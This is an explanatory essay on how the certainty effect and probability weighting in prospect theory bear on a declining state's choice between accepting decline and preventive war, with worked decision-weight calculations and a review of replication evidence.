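# The Certainty Effect and Probability Weighting in the Choice Between Certain Decline and Risky War

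## The choice between accepting decline and going to war

When a rival is growing stronger, a government can accept that its state will end up the weaker of the two, or it can fight while it still has a fair chance of winning. Scholars of international relations call the second option preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a weaker position to fight later. Governments have long faced this choice, and one that falls behind a rival in artificial intelligence may come to believe that it faces the same choice.

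Experimental psychology has found two tendencies that may affect how leaders choose between accepting decline and going to war. People give extra weight to outcomes they regard as certain, which is called the certainty effect. More generally, they let a probability influence them by more or less than its size warrants, which is called probability weighting. Accepting decline looks like a sure loss and war looks like a gamble, so these tendencies probably favour war in some cases, but not all. To see which, it helps to start with what a government free of both tendencies would do.

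### When the motive is strong

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), argued that the strength of the motive for preventive war depends on four expectations: how fast the state is losing military power relative to its rival, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win a war now with losses it can bear. He added the leaders' attitude to risk, the military's influence on policy and the leaders' domestic political security. Because the decline is relative, a state that grows every year can still have the motive if its rival grows faster. The motive depends on the balance of power as leaders perceive it, rather than the actual balance.

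A state's current chance of winning explains a good deal about why it might not fight. Levy argues that weaker states rarely start preventive wars because they would probably lose. A state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent faces no pressing threat. The motive for preventive war should therefore be strongest for a state that is still strong enough to win but expects that to change.

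In his later essay *Preventive War*, Levy adds that leaders react more strongly to a shift in power they think is permanent. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy considers that expectation the critical reason for appeasement. Speed also matters because a fast shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation, and because leaders who do not know how large the final gap will be judge it partly by the speed. Some shifts also cross a threshold, most obviously the acquisition of nuclear weapons, and these can provoke a single strike when a gradual shift would not. Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 are the usual examples.

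Preventive war differs from preemption, in which a state strikes because it expects an attack at any moment. Levy classifies the strike on the Iraqi reactor as preventive and Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as preemptive.

Most declining states do not go to war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from building nuclear weapons. Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient. He quotes Bismarck, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

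### The two options as prospects

A prospect is an option written as a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose leaders score their state's position on a scale where today's position is 100. If they stay at peace, they believe, the position will fall to 60 for sure. This is certain decline: the option of not fighting, when leaders believe it will surely leave their state weaker than its rival. If they fight and win, they keep everything except the cost of the war, and end at 90. If they fight and lose, they end at 10. With *p* for the chance of victory, the two prospects are:

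- Certain decline: 60 with probability 1.
- War: 90 with probability *p*, and 10 with probability 1 − *p*.

Expected utility, the standard measure of a rational choice under risk, is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Certain decline is worth 60, victory 90 and defeat 10. If the chance of victory is 0.7, war is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66, so a rational government fights. At a chance of 0.55, it accepts decline, because war is worth only 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 10 = 54. The two options are equal when the chance of victory is 0.625.

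Most of Levy's conditions change the values in this calculation. A larger future gap lowers the 60 that peace would leave the state with. If that value falls to 50, war becomes the better option at any chance of victory above one half. A likely later war on bad terms also lowers the value of waiting. If fighting now would be more destructive, the values of both victory and defeat are lower.

The least realistic part of the example is that decline has a probability of 1. Leaders do not know how far their power will fall, what the rival will want, or whether diplomacy will help, and Levy concludes that inaction is a gamble too. Even modest doubt about decline can change which choice is better. If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival stumbles and the declining state keeps its full 100, peace is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68. The government with a 0.7 chance of victory should then stay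 at peace as well.

### Why the two sides do not simply settle

One objection to calling the choice to go to war rational is that war destroys things, so some division of whatever the states are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. In James Fearon's model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), such a division always exists, but the rising state cannot bind itself to respect it.

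In the model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, without end. Each values the next period's share at a fraction δ of this period's. A makes a demand, and B either gives way or fights; the winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ in the first period and a higher *p*₂ in every period after that. War costs B an amount *C*. Once A has grown stronger it will demand as much as B will put up with, which works out at *p*₂ + *C*(1 − δ) per period. B can foresee this. The most that A can offer in compensation is the entire prize in the first period, and B attacks if even that is too little. Fearon shows that this happens when

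$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > C(1-\delta)^2$$

In words, B attacks when its coming loss of power is large compared with its cost of fighting.

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stream of prizes worth 10, and war reduces B's payoff by 2. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to B. The best available peace gives B 1 now and a tenth of the prize in each later period, for a total of 1.9, so B fights. If A's chance is about to rise only from 0.6 to 0.65, fighting is worth 2 and the best peace is worth 2.35, so B accepts peace.

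In this model, war occurs even though both states know the odds, understand each other's motives and would like to avoid the costs of fighting. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to live under, even if it never expects the rival to invade. Fearon uses 1914 as an example. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to head off an Austrian and German attack, but a stronger Russia would have had every reason to break the promise, so it was not worth making. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and Fearon thinks the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

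Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), finds that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power are the common mechanism behind preemptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory.

Preventive war can be explained without bias, so a declining state's attack is not by itself evidence that its leaders gave probabilities distorted weights. A psychological explanation is needed only when leaders fight even though the odds favour peace, or hold back even though the odds favour war.

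### What prospect theory changes

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose under risk. It differs from expected utility theory in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, rather than only by the final position, and they do not weight outcomes by their actual probabilities.

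Levy was already using the theory in 1987, when he reported experiments in which people preferred a gamble to a certain loss even when the gamble was worse on average, typically by 20 to 30 per cent. He attributed this to the certainty effect, the steeper value curve for losses, and the habit of judging outcomes against the status quo. He also inferred that a rising state, which expects a nearly certain gain, should avoid gambling on war. This contradicts the political scientist A. F. K. Organski's claim that the rising challenger starts the war.

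That mixture needs taking apart, because its ingredients do not all push the same way.

The reference point is the situation against which a decision-maker measures gains and losses. Leaders who measure from today's 100 see certain decline as a loss of 40, victory as a loss of 10 and defeat as a loss of 90. Leaders who have already accepted a decline to 60 see the same three outcomes as no change, a gain of 30 and a loss of 50. The first group is therefore choosing among losses, while the second is deciding whether to risk what it has.

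The value function converts these gains and losses into felt value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe it as concave for gains and convex for losses, which means it flattens as amounts grow in either direction. They also describe it as steeper for losses than for gains, so it drops faster below the reference point than it climbs above it. These two properties are separate, but writers on foreign policy can easily confuse them.

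Loss aversion is the steepness. A loss of 30 hurts more than a gain of 30 pleases. People often cite it as the reason declining states gamble, but in the example it does nothing of the kind. For leaders who count from 100, every outcome is a loss, so making losses hurt twice as much doubles the pain of both options and leaves their order unchanged. For leaders who count from 60, loss aversion is a reason for peace. At a 0.7 chance of victory, with losses counting double, war is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 2 × 50 = −9, against 0 for staying put. These leaders turn down a war that expected utility recommends. (If victory would lift the state above its reference point, the sums get messier, and loss aversion can cut either way.)

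Diminishing sensitivity, the flattening of the value curve as losses grow, is what makes people gamble when they face losses. The step from losing nothing to losing 40 feels larger than the step from losing 40 to losing 80. A certain loss of 40 already carries most of the pain of a bigger loss, so people will risk the bigger one for a chance of a much smaller one. A square-root curve makes the arithmetic easy, though it exaggerates the effect. On this curve, a loss of 10 feels like 3.2, a loss of 40 like 6.3 and a loss of 90 like 9.5. At a 0.55 chance of victory, the felt loss from war averages about 6.0, which is less than the 6.3 from accepting decline. Leaders who measure losses from 100 therefore choose the war they would refuse under expected utility.

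Probability weighting acts on the chances and is separate from the curve. A decision weight is the influence a probability has on a choice. It tends to be higher than the probability itself when the probability is small, and lower when the probability is moderate to large. Weighting a probability this way differs from getting the odds wrong. A minister can believe, correctly, that a strike has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster and still treat that chance in the decision as if it were 10 per cent.

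Put the curve and the weights together and the result is a fourfold pattern, which the online text *Prospect theory implementation* sets out as follows:

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Avoids risk | Seeks risk |
| Low probability | Seeks risk | Avoids risk |

The familiar rule that people take risks to avoid losses comes from the top row. There the weights strengthen the effect of the curve, because people overweight a slim chance of escaping a likely loss. In the bottom row the weights work against the curve and can reverse its effect.

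These findings may not carry over to governments, partly because scholars still dispute how to identify a state's reference point. *An Assessment of Prospect Theoretical Applications in Foreign Policy* lists this problem among the reasons to question how reliable such applications are. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis report an experiment in which Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. Their reference point depended more on votes than on policy. If the same is true of leaders in a crisis, a prime minister may measure gains and losses from the last election result while an analyst measures them by military strength. But members of parliament answering an experimenter's questions are in a different situation from a cabinet deciding on war.

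Barbara Vis and Dieuwertje Kuijpers, in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making* (2018), report that applications of the theory to foreign policy typically ignore probability weighting, although it is a crucial component. Ignoring it can reverse the prediction for a declining state. Suppose the state will certainly lose 5 points if it stays at peace, while a strike on its rival has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding with no loss and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 points. The average loss is the same. An analyst who knows only that people facing losses take risks will predict the strike. But if leaders weight the 5 per cent chance as if it were 10 per cent, the strike's weighted loss is 10 points, and they will prefer to accept the decline unless their sensitivity to additional losses falls sharply as losses grow. When a state has only a small chance of winning a war, giving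 that chance extra weight makes fighting more attractive instead.

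## Why a certain loss weighs more than a probable one

Expected utility theory gives no special importance to the certainty of an option such as accepting decline. The French economist Maurice Allais thought real people choose differently. In 1952 he put pairs of imaginary gambles to fellow economists at a Paris conference, and published his argument the following year.

His best-known example involves two choices. In one, a person can have:

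- 1 million for certain, or
- a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

In the other, nothing is certain:

- an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, or
- a 10 per cent chance of 5 million.

Many people take the certain million when they can get it, and go for the 5 million when they can't. Each answer looks sensible, but nobody who maximises expected utility can give both. Let nothing have a value of 0, and write *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the values of 1 million and 5 million. Taking the certain million implies

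$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1)$$

which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5). Going for the 5 million implies that 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1), the exact opposite. It makes no difference how much or how little someone cares about the extra 4 million.

Economists call this the Allais paradox. People who answer this way violate the independence axiom, the rule that an outcome two options share, at the same probability, should not affect the choice between them. In each of Allais's two choices, the options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is a million in one choice and nothing in the other. The two choices are identical once that shared part is removed.

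Allais did not think these people were making a mistake. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than ending up with nothing after a long shot, and he saw no reason a rational person should ignore that. His audience mostly treated the result as a curiosity.

### The same gamble as a gain and as a loss

Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) made the result famous using simpler gambles and smaller sums. The top prize was 4,000 Israeli pounds, when a typical Israeli family lived on about 3,000 a month. The money was imaginary, and ninety-five people answered each question.

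| | Smaller amount | Chose it | Larger amount | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 3,000 for sure | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Gain, chances cut to a quarter | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |
| Loss | lose 3,000 for sure | 8% | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 92% |
| Loss, chances cut to a quarter | 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 58% | 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 42% |

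With gains, most people took the sure 3,000 even though the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, most people switched to the larger prize, a pattern called the common-ratio effect. Expected utility theory rules out this switch because dividing both probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so the same option should still be preferred.

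With losses, the preferences reverse. Nearly everyone preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 200 more on average. When the choice was between a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of losing 3,000, a modest majority chose the gamble with the smaller loss.

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that certainty makes a gain more attractive and a loss harder to accept. In the loss problems, people tended to gamble rather than accept the sure loss. They would have accepted it if they simply liked certainty or disliked variation in outcomes. A leader who generally dislikes uncertainty may therefore still gamble when the only certain option is a loss.

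### Losing 900 for sure

Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon later applied the idea to war in *Hawkish Biases* (2009), which argued that almost all the known biases make hawkish advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. One of their examples is a choice between losing $900 for sure and taking a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing nothing. Both options lose $900 on average, but a large majority of people choose the gamble. Kahneman and Renshon attributed this to the flattening of the value curve and to the certainty effect, which they thought was "probably more important".

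Under Tversky and Kahneman's typical parameters from 1992, a loss of 900 becomes a felt loss of about 398, and a loss of 1,000 becomes about 436.5. (These figures leave out loss aversion, which would not change their order.) If people weighted a 90 per cent chance of losing 1,000 at exactly 0.9, the gamble would have a felt loss of 0.9 × 436.5, or about 393, only slightly better than a certain loss of 900. But the 1992 parameters give that chance a decision weight of only about 0.775, which reduces the gamble's felt loss to about 338. About 55 points of the gamble's 60-point advantage therefore come from probability weighting, and the other 5 come from the curve of the value function.

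With the curve alone, the gamble feels as bad as a sure loss of about $887. Including the weighting lowers that figure to about $750. A person with these parameters would refuse any settlement that cost more than $750 and take the gamble instead, even though its average loss is $900. The average loss from the gamble can therefore be about 20 per cent larger than the settlement before the person prefers to settle, which is at the bottom of the range that Levy reported in 1987.

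In this calculation the certain loss itself is not inflated, since its weight is exactly 1. It is the probable loss that shrinks.

The 1979 loss problem is an even clearer case, because the curve alone predicts the wrong choice. With the same parameters and no weighting, losing 3,000 for sure feels like 1,148 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 feels like 1,183, so people should prefer the sure loss. Weighting the 80 per cent chance at 0.67 reduces the gamble to 989, which makes the sure loss the worse option. When both probabilities are a quarter as large, the gamble on 4,000 becomes the worse option, because a 25 per cent chance of losing 3,000 feels like 337 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000 feels like 380. Going from 100 to 80 per cent and going from 25 to 20 per cent both reduce the probability by a fifth, but the first removes a third of the weight and the second only about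 an eighth.

Kahneman and Renshon also use a Russian roulette example that Kahneman and Tversky included in their 1979 paper. Most people feel they should pay more to reduce the bullets in a revolver from one to none than from four to three, although each removal lowers the chance of death by one-sixth. Kahneman and Tversky noted that ordinary economic reasoning implies the opposite, because someone who may well die anyway has less use for the money and should be more willing to spend it.

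Under the 1992 parameters, removing the last bullet from a six-chamber revolver has a weight of about 0.23, and going from four bullets to three has a weight of about 0.11. Removing one bullet when all six chambers are loaded has a weight of about 0.30, more than any other step. These figures are only an illustration, because the parameters come from gambles over money. A state facing certain decline is in a position like that of someone facing six loaded chambers, so any option that makes the loss very likely instead of certain looks better than its odds justify.

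Kahneman and Renshon expect leaders on the losing side of a war to behave the same way, and to be tempted to fight on when they have only a slim chance of avoiding the worst. As evidence from outside gambling, they cite Jeffrey Rachlinski's experiment on imaginary lawsuits. People with a weak case were far more likely to press on with costly litigation if they saw the outcome as a loss than if they saw it as a gain. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that the experiments behind their list of biases did not involve conflict, and they ask historians to treat each bias as a hypothesis and check it against what leaders believed at the time. They also think that calling an outcome certain gives an argument more rhetorical force than it deserves. If so, a minister who calls decline inevitable has an advantage in cabinet over a colleague who calls it likely.

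### How often the effect appears

In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. The original results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions and for 12 of the 13 contrasts that matter for the theory, though the effects were often somewhat weaker than in 1979. The answers to these questions are therefore about as reliable as anything in psychology, but it is less clear how far they extend to other questions.

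In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reviewed 39 articles containing 143 experimental designs and 14,909 observations. They found that the effect appears more often when the experimenter cuts the probabilities sharply and when the middle prize is close to the top one, both of which are true of Kahneman and Tversky's problem.

The evidence for the Allais paradox is weaker. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it "a fragile empirical finding". The paradox is more likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the top one, and the odds are stated directly rather than as a gamble within a gamble. In some designs, people's choices tend to show the opposite pattern.

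A declining state only partly meets these conditions. National decline is a large stake, but nobody presents it to a cabinet with stated probabilities.

Researchers also dispute whether people are responding to certainty itself. Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher (2020) pointed out that in the standard problems the sure option is also the only one that cannot leave a person with nothing. They separated the two features by adding gambles in which neither option was certain but only one could pay nothing. People avoided the chance of getting nothing, and the evidence for a separate certainty effect was "weak to nonexistent".

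If the same thing holds for losses, it would change the prediction for war. The gamble in the 900-dollar problem may attract people because it offers a chance of losing nothing, which few wars do. A victory that meant losing 10 points on the scale used earlier would lack that attraction, even though it is still better than a decline of 40. This is an inference from experiments on gains, and an experiment with losses could easily test it.

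Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, found more mixed results with Allais-type choices. Probability weighting explained part of people's choices, but part depended on how the outcomes of the two options were paired, which a theory that values each option separately cannot explain.

### Whether noise could produce the effect

The most serious criticism of the past few years is that the choices may not reveal people's underlying preferences. People given the same choice twice often answer differently, and McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that this inconsistency alone can produce a common-ratio effect.

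Suppose someone who obeys expected utility theory values the sure 3,000 at 8 points more than the gamble, but passing moods and slips shift each comparison at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. She will choose the sure amount about 79 per cent of the time. Cutting both probabilities to a quarter of their original values reduces the true difference to 2 points but leaves the noise unchanged, so she will choose the safer option only about 58 per cent of the time. A researcher who sees this drop will report a common-ratio effect, even though the person choosing gives certainty no extra weight.

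McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people online for valuations as well as choices. In one question, participants gave the sure amount they would consider as good as, say, an 80 per cent chance of a given prize. In a paired question, they gave the amount that, if received with a 25 per cent chance, would be as good as a 20 per cent chance of the same prize. Under expected utility theory, the two answers should match. People who give certainty extra weight should give a smaller amount in the first question. The valuations showed no systematic tendency of this kind, though individuals varied a great deal.

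That looked like a severe blow to the certainty effect. Two replies have since recovered much of the ground.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that the valuation method also has problems. Comparing average valuations gives a biased answer unless people are exactly risk-neutral. Comparing how often one valuation exceeds the other depends on assumptions about how the errors in the two valuations are related. They also question whether the noise in people's choices is of the kind that causes the trouble. If moods change how much a person values money, the effect of mood shrinks along with the probabilities, and someone who obeys expected utility theory should choose the safer option equally often in both versions.

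They prefer a stricter test on the original choices. In the example above, noise lowered the woman's chance of choosing the safer option from 79 per cent to 58 per cent, but it could not lower it below half, because she still prefers that option. Under the stricter test, a common-ratio effect therefore counts only when a majority takes the sure option and a majority then switches to the riskier one. By the looser standard, 78 per cent of the 143 designs in the earlier review show the effect. By the stricter one, 41 per cent show it and 7 per cent show the reverse.

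Noise could still explain the switch. Suppose two-thirds of a population prefer the safer option in both versions, but choose it reliably only when it is certain and otherwise choose at random. The share taking the safer option then falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the majority switches without anyone's preferences violating expected utility theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that this is possible, but reply that a test which allows for so much noise can detect almost nothing. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people who followed prospect theory. The test that allows for this noise rejected expected utility in 3 of them, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. That seems a strong reason to prefer the majority test, although it does not rule out this kind of noise in real people.

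Researchers can use response times to infer preferences without first settling the argument about noise models. For *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of gambles, repeating each pair 11 times. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them and slowly when the options are close. The researchers counted a student as preferring one option only if, for every time limit, the student had chosen it at least as often as the other within that limit. When a student's answers meet this condition, every model in a very wide class that fits the data implies the same preference.

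The condition identified the student's preference in about 89 per cent of cases. In one set, students chose between 16 Swiss francs for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 21, and then between a 25 per cent chance of 16 and a 20 per cent chance of 21. Across the three sets of this type, 9 to 14 per cent truly preferred the riskier option when the other was certain, compared with 52 to 65 per cent when neither was certain. Of the three sets of Allais-type choices, two showed a smaller difference and one showed none. These results are hard to attribute to noise, though they come from one group of students in one laboratory.

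### Where certainty changes the choice

In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), who also ran the valuation study, recruited 2,102 people and varied two numbers that earlier researchers had rarely varied: the gamble's chance of paying out and how sharply the probabilities fall in the second choice. They found both the common-ratio effect and the Allais paradox when these numbers were close to the classic ones. The common-ratio effect weakened as the cut in probabilities became smaller and disappeared at the two smallest cuts. The Allais pattern reversed when the gamble had a low chance of paying out, which neither prospect theory with its usual assumptions nor its main competitors predict. The most common combination of preferences accounted for only 15 per cent of individual observations.

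The certainty effect holds for choices similar to the problems that made it famous, but it weakens or reverses elsewhere. An analyst should be most willing to rely on it when the alternative to a sure loss is a larger loss that is very likely but not certain. For a declining state, that alternative is a war it would probably lose but that offers some chance of escaping decline. If the war has close to even odds, the experiments give less support for assuming that the certainty of decline will push leaders towards war.

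The options also have to be close in value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what a person following prospect theory would choose in 3,645 versions of the common-ratio problem. The preference switched in only 383 of them, about one in ten, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20 per cent of the gamble's average payoff. These versions covered gains, but the logic should carry over to losses. Extra weight on certainty can sway a government that is nearly undecided between decline and war, but it is unlikely to sway one that expects to lose twice as much from war as from decline.

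### Losses, and stakes that matter

Preventive war is a decision about losses, but most of this evidence is about gains. Allais used prizes, and the whole argument about noise since 2024 concerns prizes too. For losses, the main support comes from the 1979 problems and their replication, along with the large majority that Kahneman and Renshon describe in the 900-dollar problem.

In the 1979 problem with a sure loss, 92 per cent of people gambled to avoid it. That preference is clear, but a very flat value curve could also explain it without any effect of certainty. Only the majority's switch to the smaller loss when neither loss was certain shows that certainty matters, and that majority was 58 per cent to 42. Among 95 people that is 55 against 40, and if people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The 19-country replication covered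 losses as well as gains, so the evidence does not come from those 95 people alone. But nobody has published, for losses, a repeated-choice study like the Zurich one or a map of the effect like the 2026 one.

This gap matters for policy because the two explanations lead to different advice. If leaders gamble because further losses hardly register, some doubt about whether decline will happen should have little effect on their choice. Even a small doubt should have a large effect if they gamble because the decline is certain. On the 1992 parameters, a loss has over a fifth less weight when it is 90 per cent likely than when it is certain.

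Another difficulty is that ethics and budgets make it nearly impossible to run experiments in which people really lose large sums. The participants in Zurich took home about 22 francs on average, and the people who faced losing a month's income in 1979 were only imagining it. The Allais review suggests that the effect does not depend on small amounts, since large hypothetical payoffs made the paradox more likely to appear. Experience may weaken the effect. John List and Michael Haigh (2005) found that professional traders violated expected utility theory in Allais-type choices less often than students did, though traders make thousands of similar decisions and get quick feedback.

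In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) ran seven studies with 2,391 participants to test whether people choose more consistently when they will play a gamble many times. Repeated play reduced the certainty effect but did not eliminate it. Leaders deciding on war rarely have the advantage of repeated play, because a government will decide only once whether to fight a rising rival.

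## How to calculate the choice with decision weights

The calculations so far have borrowed their decision weights from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). For losses, the probability weighting function in that paper is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{d}}{\left(p^{d} + (1-p)^{d}\right)^{1/d}}$$

where *p* is the probability of a loss and *w*(*p*) is its decision weight. If *d* were 1, every weight would equal its probability. A lower *d* raises the weights of small probabilities and reduces those of large ones. The 1992 estimate for losses is 0.69, which gives these weights:

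| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 70% | 58.8% |
| 90% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

The weight is higher than the probability up to about 38 per cent and lower after that.

The top two rows need caution because Tversky and Kahneman considered the formula a good approximation only between 5 and 95 per cent. They noted that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, collect evidence that many people ignore such risks, including homeowners who don't insure against floods and drivers who run red lights. The formula cannot represent people who ignore these risks.

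The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. On a computer, each student chose between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. These choices were used to find the sure amount the student considered equivalent to the gamble. The median student treated a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, and a 95 per cent chance as equivalent to losing $84. The fitted formulas give $8 and $83.

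The felt loss is the size of the loss raised to the power 0.88. This exponent produces the flattening of the value function described earlier, which is slight at 0.88.

### A worked case

Suppose a state that accepts decline is certain to lose 100 points. If it goes to war, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 70 per cent chance of losing 150 points. These numbers are illustrative.

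1. Multiply each loss by its probability. Decline has an expected loss of 100 and war has an expected loss of 0.7 × 150 = 105, so expected loss favours decline.
2. Convert the losses into felt losses. A loss of 100 becomes 57.5, and a loss of 150 becomes 82.2.
3. Convert the probabilities into decision weights. Certainty keeps its weight of 1, and 70 per cent becomes 0.588.
4. Multiply the felt losses by the weights. Decline comes to 57.5 and war to 0.588 × 82.2 = 48.3, so felt loss favours war.

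Repeating the last step with the undistorted probability shows which part of the theory is responsible for the choice of war. War then comes to 0.7 × 82.2, or about 57.5, which is level with decline. The curve of the value function offsets war's five extra points of expected loss, and probability weighting alone tips the choice to war.

Loss aversion does not affect this calculation because every outcome is a loss or zero. If victory would leave the state better off than its reference point, the analyst has to multiply the felt losses by 2.25, the 1992 estimate of loss aversion. The analyst then values the gain separately, with a *d* of 0.61, and subtracts it from the multiplied losses.

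The chance of success in this example can fall a long way before leaders with these parameters prefer decline, which always has a felt loss of 57.5:

| Chance of success | Expected loss from war | Felt loss, undistorted probabilities | Felt loss, decision weights | Choice with decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90 | 49.3 | 42.6 | War |
| 30% | 105 | 57.6 | 48.3 | War |
| 20% | 120 | 65.8 | 55.0 | War |
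| 15% | 127.5 | 69.9 | 59.0 | Decline |
| 10% | 135 | 74.0 | 63.7 | Decline |

By expected loss, war is worth fighting only if the chance of success is above one in three. The curvature of the value function lowers that threshold to 30 per cent, and adding the decision weights lowers it to about 17 per cent. At this last threshold, war has an expected loss of 125, a quarter more than the certain loss from decline.

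### When a war can end in several ways

Most wars have more than two possible outcomes. For these wars, weighting each probability separately, as the 1979 version of prospect theory did, can lead the formula to pick an option that is worse whatever happens. Economists call this a violation of dominance. Suppose military planners divide the 70 per cent chance of losing 150 into seven different defeats, each with a 10 per cent chance and a loss slightly under 150. A 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.170, so the seven weights add up to 1.19. The formula then rates the war as worse than a certain loss of 150, even though the war's loss would always be smaller and might be zero.

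Tversky and Kahneman avoided the problem in 1992 by weighting cumulative probabilities, an approach the economist John Quiggin had proposed a decade earlier. For losses it works as follows:

1. List the losses from worst to mildest.
2. Give the worst loss the weight of its own probability.
3. For the next loss, find the probability of an outcome at least that bad and look up its weight. Subtract the weight of all the worse outcomes.
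4. Continue to the mildest loss, then multiply each felt loss by its weight and add up the results.

A war might have a 10 per cent chance of a crushing defeat with a loss of 300, a 60 per cent chance of a limited defeat with a loss of 125, and a 30 per cent chance of no loss. The expected loss is 105, the same as before.

| Outcome | Probability | Probability of this or worse | Decision weight | Felt loss | Weight × felt loss |
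|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 300 | 10% | 10% | 0.170 | 151.3 | 25.7 |
| Lose 125 | 60% | 70% | 0.588 − 0.170 = 0.418 | 70.0 | 29.2 |
| Lose nothing | 30% | 100% | 1 − 0.588 = 0.412 | 0 | 0 |

War now comes to 55.0. It still beats decline at 57.5, but it has lost most of its advantage. The crushing defeat has a weight well above its probability because it is both unlikely and the worst outcome. The limited defeat has a weight almost a third below its probability because it is the middle outcome.

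An analyst who reduces a war to "win" or "lose" will therefore tend to overstate its appeal to leaders who consider a disaster possible.

### Gambling against likely losses, caution toward unlikely ones

The fourfold pattern was clear in the 1992 experiment. This is how often the 25 students preferred the gamble to its average value:

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 50% or more | 10% | 87% |
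| Probability of 10% or less | 78% | 20% |

The worked case belongs with the likely losses in the top right, while a strike that will probably succeed belongs in the bottom right. In the earlier example of such a strike, leaders chose between a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 100 and a certain decline of 5. The felt loss is 4.1 for the decline and 0.111 × 57.5 = 6.4 for the strike, so leaders with these parameters accept the decline.

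For a gamble with one possible loss and otherwise no loss, the formulas predict a switch from caution to risk-taking when the chance of loss reaches about one in four. That matches the data, in which the median student treated a 25 per cent chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $23.50.

This is awkward for theories of preventive war. Levy expects the motive to be strongest in a state that can still win, but probability weighting adds most to the appeal of war when the state will probably lose, and it makes a state that will probably win more cautious. This suggests that the bias matters most in wars that a calculating government would refuse.

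### How much the parameters vary

A *d* of 0.69 is one estimate from one small group. Tversky and Kahneman found 0.61 for gains, and cite a study by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho that put it at 0.56, also for gains. Two more recent estimates come from experiments on gains by Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. They are quoted in a critical reply by Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger’s Experiment*. Putting each set of parameters into the worked case moves the threshold a good deal:

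| Source of the parameters | *d* | Exponent for value | Chance of success above which war wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, no distortion | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Bernheim and Sprenger, second experiment | 0.766 | 0.982 | 25% |
| Bernheim and Sprenger, first experiment | 0.715 | 0.941 | 20% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, losses | 0.69 | 0.88 | 17% |
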